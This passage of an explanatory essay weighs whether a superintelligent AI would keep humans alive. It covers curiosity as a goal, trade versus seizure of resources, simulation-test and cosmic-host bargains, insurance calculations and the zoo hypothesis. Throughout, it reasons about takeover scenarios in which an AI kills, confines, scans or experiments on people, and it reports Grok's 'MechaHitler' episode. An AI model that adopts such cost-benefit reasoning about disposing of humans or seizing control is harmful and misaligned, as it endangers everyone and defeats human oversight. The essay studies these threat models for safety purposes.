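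Musk added, much as Christiano does, that the AI would gain very little by eliminating humanity and would lose information about how humanity would have developed. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected zones for them instead. But he hoped for more than a reserve, and said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation. He claimed only that the plan improves the odds, and he doesn't think humans could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent.

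xAI's aim has stayed much the same since then. Musk had already written in January that Grok's goals were eternal curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator*. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which is absorbing xAI, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes the filing, which lists understanding "the true nature of the universe" among the company's missions.

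Musk now seems to want more from AI than curiosity. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine published on 1 December 2026, he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, and that a pro-human digital intelligence could help people flourish (reported in Romanian in Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*, 2026). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he also wanted to instil American values in AI, such as freedom of thought and action. He acknowledged that the rest of the world doesn't share all of these values but said he liked them. In 2023 he had objected to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use.

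### Studying humans to predict aliens

A superintelligence could test hypotheses and learn about the world because knowledge was useful, without being curious about anything. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that chess programs win without the dedication that human champions feel. If a superintelligence had no curiosity, the question would be whether knowledge of humans in particular was useful to it.

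A commenter in an online discussion of whether AIs would need humans argued that a superintelligence would want to study them. As it spread through space, it might eventually meet aliens, which could be the greatest threat it ever faced, so it would want to know what kinds of aliens there could be. The only case it could examine closely would be its own origin, in which a species evolved, built a technological civilisation and then built a machine. It would therefore preserve and simulate that history. The commenter thought this would hold even for a machine that wanted nothing except gold atoms, though he didn't claim it for every superintelligence.

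The main advantage of this motive over Schmidhuber's and Musk's is that nobody would have to build it in, since almost any agent with long-term goals would want to avoid losing a war with aliens. But other participants in the discussion doubted that the motive would benefit humans much. A machine that wanted to know how its makers came about would have to recreate their past, and most people in the past were poor and died young. It would also devote only a very small share of its resources to the project, since it would learn less from each additional simulation than from the one before.

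They also disagreed about how long the research would last. One thought a single generation of living people would supply more than enough data. The original commenter thought humans would be such an important clue that the machine might need billions of years to learn all it could from them. Even if he is right, the machine would study humans only if it couldn't learn more by using the same resources on something else. It could study other AIs, which might resemble the aliens it would meet if machines usually replace their makers. It could also design new forms of life to test particular hypotheses, or raise a few humans under controlled conditions.

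The argument therefore supports keeping careful records much more than keeping people alive. A machine that had copied every archive and scanned every brain could study history without the original people. It would have a reason to keep some of them only if it expected its records to be incomplete.

### Better things to study

Yudkowsky raised his main objection to Schmidhuber during questions after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He argued that a machine whose only goal is to find simple explanations for complicated observations could manufacture both. It could build a device containing a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long string that looks like noise. The machine would watch the output, fail to find a pattern, and then have the device reveal the seed.

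If the seed is 256 bits long and the output is a million, the description of the output shrinks from a million bits to a few hundred plus the length of the generator program. By the formula above, this earns the machine a bigger reward than the tide readings did, and it can earn that reward again a moment later with a new seed. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that such devices would satisfy the drive thousands or millions of times more per second than conversations with humans would.

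Humans find the scheme hollow, but a machine that pursued only what the formula measures would have no reason to agree. A designer could exclude the seeds by changing the formula to reward only patterns that help explain something else. The designer would then have to be sure that the new formula had no similar loophole that a superintelligence could find.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the objection to other goals with the example of an AI that loves symmetry. They argue that such an AI would have better options than keeping humans for their matching left and right sides or the car wheels they manufacture. It could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something much more symmetrical, or turn a city into factories that made symmetrical objects faster than people do.

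The essay then supposes that the AI has an odd idea of symmetry by which humans are the best specimens. It would still prefer the most symmetrical humans it could get, so it might clone one person many times or engineer improved ones. It would also want as many of them as its resources allowed, and letting them roam freely would use more resources than confining them, so they would probably end up in something like a farm.

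Egg farming shows what happens when people need a particular animal. Chickens are the cheapest way to make eggs, so farmers keep a great many of them. But farm managers care mainly about the number of eggs, and they keep the birds in very unpleasant conditions because that costs the least. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and some meat chickens now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the desire for cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that valued humans for the truths they produce would likewise have no reason to make those humans happy or free unless happiness or freedom made them produce more.

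They take another example from biology. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under artificial conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some of the beetles became worse at laying eggs, others took longer to mature, and some cannibalised larvae, but none learned to eat less. The experiment shows that a selection target can be met in ways that have little to do with what people had in mind. It doesn't show how an AI would behave, because a superintelligence could understand what people hope for, and natural selection can't.

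Patel raised a version of the same problem with Musk, saying that humans may be more interesting than rocks but asking whether they are more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that the AI would want variety as well as quantity, and that more identical robots would add very little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that the AI could get variety by making the robots different from one another. He also notes that understanding the universe and finding it interesting are separate goals. An AI that wanted to understand the universe could predict humanity's future most easily if humanity did not develop any further.

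Musk's answer is better than his critics allow, at least for some machines. Yudkowsky and Soares show that humans would be a poor use of most of a curious machine's resources, but for the machine to keep them, humans need only be a good use of about a billionth of those resources. If the machine's interest in each subject falls as it learns more, as the value of resources does for the "doubling" machine in the previous section, it will spread its attention over many subjects. The first few facts about humans could then be worth more to it than one more fact about its billionth kind of robot. Patel himself suggested an outcome like this, where humans stay on Earth while a million varieties of robot settle other star systems.

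But the machine would still want to learn about humans using as few resources as possible. Even if humans were more worth studying at the margin than any other subject, studying eight billion free people would also have to be a better use of resources than studying a few thousand confined ones or an archive of scans. By Greenblatt's estimates, preserving Earth would take about a thousand times the resources of keeping scans, and a curious machine would use the extra resources only for information it couldn't get from the scans.

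### What a curious keeper would do with people

Alexander thinks the plan would be dangerous even if the AI found humans interesting. He writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this rarely ends well for the flies. Curiosity gives the AI a reason to find out what happens to people, but no reason to prefer that good things happen to them. It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. If it found both interesting, it could let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn most by keeping people in tanks and poking at them.

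Keeping a control group would be sound research. An experimenter can't learn what makes people flourish by studying only people who do, and the comparison is most informative if the groups start out alike and then live under very different conditions. A superintelligence with some concern for its subjects would rule out some experiments, as ethics committees require human researchers to do, but Musk's plan as he stated it in 2023 relies on curiosity instead of concern.

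Alexander also argues that the AI would get bored. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. After watching humans flourish for a thousand years, the AI might similarly be more interested in what intelligent lizard-people would do. It might even find that the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

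He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then destroy their bodies because they would be in the way. It would use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, without caring whether the simulated people were conscious. The people in the crude ones might be as simple as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Finally, it would lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The details are partly a joke, but each step follows from the aim of learning as much as possible with the least effort.

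A wish to know things can also give a machine a reason to make the world simpler. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded in training whenever it does something that looks curious. It explores the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test. But suppose it has actually learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it would know everything about an empty one. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

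These examples support his second objection, that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Human curiosity is also selective in ways that depend on human values. Most people would rather hear what one friend said about another than how many valence electrons carbon has, although the electrons matter far more to chemistry. To make an AI curious about what people think is worth knowing, developers would have to give it those preferences, which is much the same problem as giving it human values directly.

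Grok's record provides a little evidence here. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Musk complained that the model was too eager to please. The episode shows that telling a chatbot to seek the truth doesn't reliably make it do so. It is weaker evidence of what a future system would want after extensive training to seek the truth.

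Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI that valued curiosity for its own sake would have no reason to obey. Musk would presumably reply that nobody can give orders to something a million times more intelligent, which is also why he wants to settle its values beforehand.

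### How many people a researcher would need

A superintelligence that wanted to learn about humans could study everyone alive, a small group, stored scans or simulations, and each would let it answer different questions.

| What the keeper has | What it could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole living population | How large societies, markets and epidemics develop; very rare people and events | What would have happened under other conditions |
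| A few thousand living people | Common traits, physiology, life in small groups, responses to experiments | Most rare traits; anything that needs millions of people to interact |
| Stored scans | Anatomy, and whatever memories and skills the scans capture | Anything people would have done later, unless it runs the scans |
| Simulations | Responses to many conditions, repeated as often as it likes and possibly at high speed | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |

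For common traits, a small group is nearly as good as everyone. None of the writers above makes the following calculation, but it needs only textbook statistics. Suppose the keeper wants to know what share of humans have some trait, and the true share is 50 percent. If it examines *n* people at random, the typical error in its estimate, called the standard error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

If half of all people have a trait, an estimate based on 10,000 people will usually fall between 49 and 51 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With eight billion people, treated as a sample of all the humans there could be, the standard error is about 0.0006 percentage points. The keeper would have to maintain 800,000 times as many people to make its estimate about 900 times as precise, and few questions about human nature require that much precision. Under Schmidhuber's drive, such small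 corrections would also bring very little reward.

A small study population would probably miss rare traits. If one person in a million has some unusual ability, a group of 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including anyone with it, while the whole human population includes about 8,000 people who have it. If only one person in a billion has the ability, the whole population includes about eight, and the small group will almost certainly have none. Combinations of ordinary traits quickly become rare too. Just 33 independent yes-or-no traits can combine in about 8.6 billion ways, more than the number of people alive.

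The keeper could look for rare people by scanning everyone once, and it wouldn't then need to keep them alive. It could also change a scan or an embryo to produce a combination of traits that no living person has. Both methods work best when the keeper already knows what it is looking for. A large living population can produce things that it hadn't thought to look for, such as a new religion or a new disease.

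Whole societies are harder to replace. Ten thousand people can't run a stock exchange or a semiconductor industry, and a keeper that wanted to know how billions of people behave together would need either billions of people or a very good simulation. But the world economy is a single case, however many people take part in it. A keeper that wanted to compare civilisations might learn more from 800,000 separate settlements of 10,000 people each than from one connected world with the same total population. This would be a reason to keep everyone alive, but also to split them up and forbid contact.

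Musk's case is strongest for long-run history. A keeper might be able to simulate the next 10,000 years of human behavior in an afternoon, but small errors in the model could grow over the simulated centuries until the result had little to do with what real people would have done. The keeper could check the model against past history, but that covers only conditions humans have already met. To check predictions about the future, it would need real people living through that future. Destroying the original population would make that check impossible, so a keeper unsure of its model, or of what it might later want to know, would have a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible.

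How strong a reason a superintelligence would have to keep humans for study depends on how well it could model them, which nobody knows. If its simulations were accurate, it would soon have nothing left to learn from living humans. If human history were very sensitive to small events, the superintelligence might have to keep a large population undisturbed for a long time. The people in such a study could live much as they do now, but the superintelligence could not prevent their wars and epidemics without changing the history it was trying to observe.

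## Humans as workers, trading partners or insurance

A superintelligence that had learned all it wanted to know about humans might still find them useful as workers or trading partners. They could also serve as insurance, if the superintelligence suspected that someone more powerful would reward it for sparing them or punish it for killing them. Any of these uses would add to *V*, as would the information from studying them.

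### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. They can gain if each does more of the work in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning work for which it gives up less of other goods than the other party would.

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 circuits or sort 1,000 crates of scrap in a day, while a person can make one circuit or sort ten crates. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up one circuit for every crate it sorts, while the person gives up only a tenth of a circuit. If the person sorts ten crates and the machine pays five circuits for the work, the person ends the day with five circuits instead of one. The machine would have given up ten circuits to sort those crates itself, so it is five circuits better off.

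Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, lists sorting garbage among the jobs a superintelligence might give humans, since human bodies repair and reproduce themselves and do complex computation on very little energy.

Ricardo's result compares trading with leaving each other alone. It assumes that both sides keep what they own. A superintelligence could also take the land, water and sunlight that the worker lives on. If machinery running on those resources would make 50 circuits a day, the superintelligence gains five circuits by trading and 50 by taking. Trade protects the worker only if

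*g* > *r* − *k*

where *g* is the stronger party's gain from the trade, *r* is what it could produce with the worker's resources, and *k* is what it would lose by seizing them. In the example, *k* would have to exceed 45 circuits a day. A factory owner today might also make more money from a row of workers' houses than from the workers, but courts and police make *k* very large. Against a superintelligence, humans would have to supply *k* themselves.

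It doesn't help that one person's land is a tiny share of what the machine could own, because the gain from that person's work is tiny too. The comparison would also get worse with time. Better technology raises *r*, and it lowers *g* as soon as the machine can build something that sorts scrap more cheaply than a person does. Humans are rarely the most efficient solution to a problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*

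Humans would be most useful to a machine early on, while it still depended on their power stations and chip factories. Turchin argues that this is largely the same period in which they would be most dangerous to it. If the machine killed everyone while it still ran on human electricity, its computers would soon stop. Once it had its own industry and was hard to destroy, it would have no need to kill anyone for safety. He thinks there would probably be no period, or only a very short one, in which it could survive without humans but was still threatened by them. That may be right about killing everyone, but the machine wouldn't need all eight billion people to keep its power stations running.

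### Horses, ants and bees

Horses are the usual example of workers whom technology made redundant. Their population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* The same fall among humans would leave fewer than 1.6 billion of today's eight billion people. Horse numbers fell this far even though horses were still useful for some farm work, sport and rides that rich people would pay for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fall would have been steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

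Horses in 1930 could pull a cart as well as those in 1910, but their work no longer paid for their feed. They owned no pasture, so they couldn't support themselves when demand for their work fell. The comparison with humans is inexact, partly because people bred so many horses for their work, while no machine bred humans for its use. Owners could also reduce the number of horses by not replacing those that died, so we can't infer from the 80 percent figure how many horses people killed. Unlike horses, humans own the resources they live on, but this helps them only if the machine respects ownership.

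Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* that a superintelligence could trade with humans. She is answering the common claim that it would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, which usually means that ants have nothing we want or couldn't simply take. Grace replies that ants could clean places that are hard to reach, mend small cracks, drive other insects off crops, or leave our kitchens when asked, and we can't get any of these services by force. We could reward them with a little sugar. We don't hire ants because we can't explain the job or agree on terms. Humans could talk to a superintelligence, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

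Her argument shows that a large gap in ability doesn't by itself rule out trade. But it doesn't change *r*, since a machine that wanted all the sunlight would still want our land. And if we could build better ants, we would probably do that rather than negotiate with a colony.

Bees show that two species can benefit each other without any agreement. Honeybees pollinate orchards while collecting food for their colonies, so growers pay for hives. Beekeepers shelter the colonies, treat their diseases and feed them in hard winters. They also take honey, truck hives across the country and replace queens that lay too few eggs. Nearby wild bees get much less care, and farmers often spray pesticides where they feed. Humans in the bees' position would need to produce something valuable to their keeper just by living as they liked, and the keeper would need to have no easier way to get it.

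In a gentler partnership, gelada monkeys in the Ethiopian highlands let wolves hunt rodents among their herds, and the wolves mostly leave the young monkeys alone. But a wolf that attacked the herd would gain only meat and would lose good hunting, while a superintelligence would have far more ways to use what it took from humans.

### Tests inside simulations

Insurance doesn't require humans to be good at anything. The machine only has to think that killing them might turn out badly.

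In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to encourage that thought on an internet mailing list about AI. As Turchin recounts, Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would run copies of possible rogue AIs in simulated worlds and switch off any copy that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the copies, so it would have a reason to spare humanity. Nelson also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have been most effective in 2007, and would act as if he had made that one.

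Turchin wrote his message for such a machine to read. He addresses what he calls a "Young AI", which has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, and he expects it to go through everything people have written about AI. The message offers it around 40 arguments for sparing humans. To estimate the chance that it is being tested, he multiplies a 50 percent chance that it lives in a simulation, a 10 percent chance that the simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10 percent chance that the test concerns how it treats its makers:

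0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

A machine that faced a 0.5 percent risk of being switched off should be willing to devote up to 0.5 percent of its resources to avoiding it. Turchin thinks treating humans well would take less than a millionth of its resources, so the machine would gain at least 5,000 times what it gave up. He calls his three probabilities minimum estimates, but he offers little evidence for the last two.

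Donald Hobson raised a problem with this reasoning in a comment that Turchin reproduces. If a machine wants paper clips in the real world but is in a simulation, neither its actions there nor being switched off would change the number of real paper clips. It should therefore act as if its world were real, even if it strongly suspects otherwise.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gets around this by having the simulators offer real planets as a reward. He imagines that humans someday build a superintelligence that shares their goals, settle a large part of the universe, and use a little of it to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets if it prevents any rival AI but otherwise leaves the humans unharmed, and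 rewrites its own code so that it and its successors will let the humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real before rewriting its code, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

Let *q* be the chance the machine assigns to being in such a simulation. By sparing humans it gains ten planets if it is in one, and loses the use of Earth if it isn't. It comes out ahead if

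10*q* > 1 − *q*

which is true whenever *q* is more than one in eleven. Matolcsi thinks humans could run so many simulations that a new AI would consider itself more likely to be inside one than outside.

The machine has to change its own code early, while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. As it spread to more stars, it would become more and more confident that nobody would bother to simulate so large a world, and by then only the changes to its code would protect the humans. Making them permanent means solving the alignment problem for its own successors. Matolcsi replies that the machine would be wise to solve that problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

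He asks for more from an AI that cares only about its own survival. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, give it a 50 percent chance if it only left humans free, and give it at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them needlessly. But he doesn't expect any of these offers to prevent killing during the takeover. An AI in a race with rivals might lose part of its ten planets by using nuclear weapons, and it would accept that loss for a better chance at the whole universe. He writes that it might well bomb the United States, though it would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea.

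### Judges, buyers and second thoughts

A superintelligence could also worry about powerful minds in its own universe. Bostrom explores this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, where he looks for a fallback in case nobody can work out how to specify good goals for an AI. The designers would instead give the AI the goal of doing what other superintelligences, which might exist elsewhere, would want it to do. They could also give it a wish that those superintelligences could satisfy using very few resources, so that the other superintelligences would have something to offer in exchange.

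Turchin adapts the idea to an AI that has no such goal. The AI might one day want to make deals with alien AIs, which might judge its reliability by how it had treated the people who made it. He compares the AI to a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver rescues in return for a promise to pay in town. Once in town, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay unless he will later need the trust of someone who learns whether he did. Similarly, humans will already have created the AI, so it could choose to give them nothing in return, but alien AIs that learned of this might be less willing to deal with it.

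Bostrom's 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences or agreements set the norms at the largest scale, such as old alien civilisations, the owners of a simulation, or gods. Bostrom argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect those norms. This might not benefit humans, and he warns against insisting that human welfare and human norms must always prevail. Nobody knows whether the host would object to a zoo, approve of one or require one.

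Turchin suggests that a machine might keep humans, or information about them, to trade with alien AIs or sell to a benevolent AI. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares says he thinks a sale of copies of our brain states to nearby aliens is at least as likely as Matolcsi's trade. He doesn't find this reassuring, because the buyers might be kind but might instead want humans altered to suit their own tastes.

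Finally, a machine might spare humans because it couldn't undo killing them. It might regret their loss if it later needed them for research or met one of the judges or buyers just described. Turchin therefore advises it to postpone anything irreversible until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe.

This is a good reason to wait when the machine would lose nothing by waiting. But a delay also causes irreversible losses, because more galaxies would pass out of reach while the machine completed its model.

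### The insurance calculation

A machine that compares expected gains and losses would buy the insurance if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that sparing humans pays off, *B* is the size of the payoff and *C* is what the machine gives up, with both *B* and *C* as shares of everything it could eventually own. Suppose that *C* is only the sunlight that falls on Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and that the payoff is 1 percent of the same total. Then the chance must be greater than

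4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 22 million. A machine would have to be extraordinarily sure of itself to put the chance of a test, a judge or a buyer below that.

The 1 percent is close to Turchin's guess that humans are worth 1 percent of all the resources any future AI could have, or perhaps much more. He doesn't derive that figure, but he does estimate how much matter, rather than sunlight, it would take to house humanity. If a space station needs ten tons of material per person, a station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons. Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and contains only about half the solid material that is easy to reach in the inner solar system, so the station would take less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

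The more the machine would lose by sparing people, the higher the chance of a gain it would need to justify doing so. Matolcsi, using a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the loss from a year's delay at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If expanding aliens were also claiming territory, the loss might be as much as one part in 100 million. For a gain of 1 percent, the machine would then need a chance above one in a million, which is still easy to meet. But if sparing people during the takeover gave them a one in a thousand chance of defeating the machine, *C* would be 0.001, and the machine would need a chance above 10 percent. The insurance argument, like the argument from slight care, is therefore strongest after the machine has won.

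### Opposite chances

When such small chances decide the matter, chances that point the other way matter just as much. If *p*′ is the chance that sparing humans would lose the machine a payoff of the same size, the condition becomes

(*p* − *p*′) × *B* > *C*

The simulators might be testing how fast an AI can expand. A cosmic host might dislike machines that keep their makers captive, and prefer that the makers die quickly. The machine could act on the first calculation above only if it knew that the favourable chances exceed the unfavourable ones by at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody has shown how to estimate the motives of unknown beings that precisely, although a superintelligence might do better than we can.

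Turchin answers that sparing humans and killing them aren't symmetrical choices, because a machine that spares them can still kill them later. This addresses reasons for killing that can wait, such as a risk of rebellion that the machine can watch for, but not the possibility of a judge who rewards killing humans quickly.

His message also shows how easily anyone can invent such chances. He worries that hackers could use similar texts to take control of an AI, so he claims in advance that at least one of several statements is true, among them that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation and that all later "simulation prophets" are phony. If a machine gave weight to every claim of this kind, anyone who could write could manipulate it, so it would have a good reason to ignore very small chances of very large payoffs. Turchin replies that some of his chances aren't small, and if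 *p* really were 0.5 percent, this objection would be much weaker.

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, points out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own. Suppose humans win in only one world out of a thousand and run a million simulations there, while victorious AIs hold the other 999 worlds. If each of those AIs ran 100,000 simulations in which the young AI was free to do as it liked, about 99 percent of simulated AIs would be in AI-run simulations. A young AI could then be 99 percent confident that any simulators it had weren't human. Matolcsi answers that rewarding the AIs inside simulations takes far more resources than running the simulations. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up several planets to save the use of one, whereas some humans would gladly give up ten planets to save Earth.

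Bushnaq himself doubts that the number of simulations matters. He compares the problem to two people who could fight over a pie. If one would almost certainly win, they might settle without a fight, and the weaker person would get a share about equal to their small chance of winning. The humans' share would then depend on how likely they had been to control AI and how much they would give in return. Greenblatt agrees, but thinks a share of one part in 100 million should be enough to keep humans alive.

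### Who would pay for humans in particular

Soares mainly doubts that the buyers would have enough to offer. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every chance event splits the world into branches, so there may be branches in which people much like us succeeded where we failed. Those people would have to pay for our survival. But if success would have required 75 coin flips to all land differently, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² has any survivors. Even if they gave up their entire universe, they could buy only a single star in each losing branch.

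Survivors are more common in branches that split from ours longer ago, but they are also less attached to us. People whose branch split off last year would remember us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are too. People whose branch split off centuries ago might have done much better, but they would have vast numbers of lost populations to choose from and would struggle to tell civilisations that really died from ones that never existed. Other AIs would also be bidding, and one that wanted staples could offer its own planets in exchange for ours.

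Greenblatt and Matolcsi reply in the comments that history is more sensitive to chance than the 75 coin flips suggest. Tiny random events decide which people are born, and one person's work can change the odds of a catastrophe. If Soares believes that his own career makes a catastrophe even one part in ten billion less likely, he should also believe that a single random event before his birth changed that probability by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares accepts that 75 such events would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, but he doubts that they would be enough now.

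The buyers could also be aliens. Greenblatt guesses that evolved species control about half of all resources, that they care a great deal about not being exterminated, and that many would pay a moderate amount to save other species from it. He thinks the trade would probably work even if they controlled only a thousandth. Soares also considers a coalition of kind aliens a more likely buyer than our surviving relatives. But he says that if such aliens exist, we will owe our survival to them and little of it to our promises.

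Even humans with enough resources to hand over the promised planets might no longer want to. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, argues that nobody today can bind people who will live after the danger has passed. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but would ignore the vow as a rich adult. Matolcsi thinks an adult who had made the vow solemnly would probably spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Turchin adds that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their promise either, and might put the chance at 50 percent. A promise of ten planets would then be worth five to it, which is still more than the one it gives up.

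### What each bargain would secure

Matolcsi would pay the full ten planets only if the AI left people on Earth alone, and he would deduct from that in proportion to how many it had killed. He would add ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't really object to. He would pay two for a small human population that lives permanently in freedom. He would also pay two if the AI killed everyone but scanned their brains first and ran the scans in a virtual world, provided that the copies had experiences like those of living people.

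These rewards could lead a machine to choose the scans over leaving Earth alone. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, and that running the scans would use almost none of its resources. If it leaves Earth alone, it can expect to gain 0.5 planets in the simulation and lose 0.95 in the real world. If it kills everyone and runs the scans, it can expect to gain 0.1 planets. It would prefer to leave Earth alone only if it put the chance of being in a simulation above one in nine. If the simulators offered 30 planets for leaving Earth alone, a 5 percent chance would be enough.

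The other uses would require even less of a keeper. Turchin calculates that a small group of people would need a space base of a few thousand tons, while the information about them would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computer memory. If the machine must kill people, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or scanning them so that it could rebuild them later. That would meet most of his own objection to irreversible acts. He thinks a machine would have no reason to torture people it meant to sell, because this would ruin the trade, but a buyer might not care whether they had been tortured.

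| Use for humans | The least a keeper would have to do | What would end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Feed and house people whose work is worth more than their upkeep and their land | A cheaper machine |
| Trade by agreement | Pay enough for people to accept, and leave them their property | A gain from seizing the property that exceeds the gain from trade |
| Passing a simulated test | Run scans of people for partial payment, or leave them free on Earth for full payment | Confidence that the world is real, unless the machine has bound itself |
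| A good name among other powerful minds | Whatever it guesses those minds would approve of | Evidence that nobody is watching or that the watchers don't mind |
| Sale to aliens | Store records good enough to sell | The sale, after which the buyer decides |
| Avoiding an irreversible loss | Keep frozen brains or scans from which it could rebuild people | A complete model of the universe in which humans have no use |

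A machine could have several of these reasons at once, and the most demanding one would determine how people lived. A machine that kept scans to sell but also took Matolcsi's offer seriously might leave Earth alone. Workers are different because their usefulness depends on what they do each day. A keeper that wanted their labour would have a reason to keep them healthy, but also to stop feeding anyone too old or too ill to work.

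## Watching a less capable people or species without interfering

A keeper that wanted only information from humans might watch them and otherwise leave them alone. Some astronomers have suggested that aliens already treat us this way. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), John Ball proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it has set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find these aliens, because they don't want us to and have the technology to stay hidden.

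Ball was trying to explain why we see no sign of anyone else, a puzzle named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) explains why the silence is odd. Rocky planets in our galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average. If life is common, and technology takes about as long to appear elsewhere as it did here, other technological species should have appeared 2.5 billion years before us on average. Yet none has ever taken over Earth, since that would have cut short our own evolutionary history.

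The zoo hypothesis works only if the aliens have a motive for holding back. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) lists three that supporters have suggested: the aliens think us too primitive, they think it dangerous to interfere with a civilisation at our stage, or their anthropologists and historians find us a useful example of such a civilisation. The astronomer Frank Drake adds wonder and perhaps amusement, and compares the aliens to people who watch wildlife from a blind.

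Aliens who thought us primitive might introduce themselves once we had matured, but alien historians who wanted an unspoiled example would have a reason never to do so. Drake also doubts that a general ethic of non-intervention exists, since human history doesn't support the idea and we would probably not follow such an ethic if we were colonising other stars.

### One defector is enough

The main objection is that every alien civilisation would have to comply. A single one that sent us a message would end the zoo. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations and each has a 99 percent chance of obeying the rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

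0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Within a civilisation, every group able to reach us would have to comply too.

Supporters of the hypothesis answer that the civilisations might not be independent. The first one in the galaxy could have taught its rules to the second, which taught them to the third, and so on. Forgan tested whether there would have been time for this. If *T* is the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light, he calculates

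*H* = *c*²*T*² − *d*²

When *H* is positive, a message from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, but when *H* is negative, the younger one develops without having heard from the older. For example, if a civilisation appears 10,000 years after its predecessor and 30,000 light years away, *H* is negative, and the younger civilisation has 20,000 years to form its own views before the rules arrive.

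Forgan first scattered civilisations at random around a ring of the galaxy. He ran this model 10,000 times for each of five sets of assumptions, and *H* kept switching between positive and negative. He then used a fuller simulation that included the history of star formation. Even when he made civilisations rare, the chain broke at least once in each of the 30 runs, and in a more crowded galaxy *H* was mostly further below zero.

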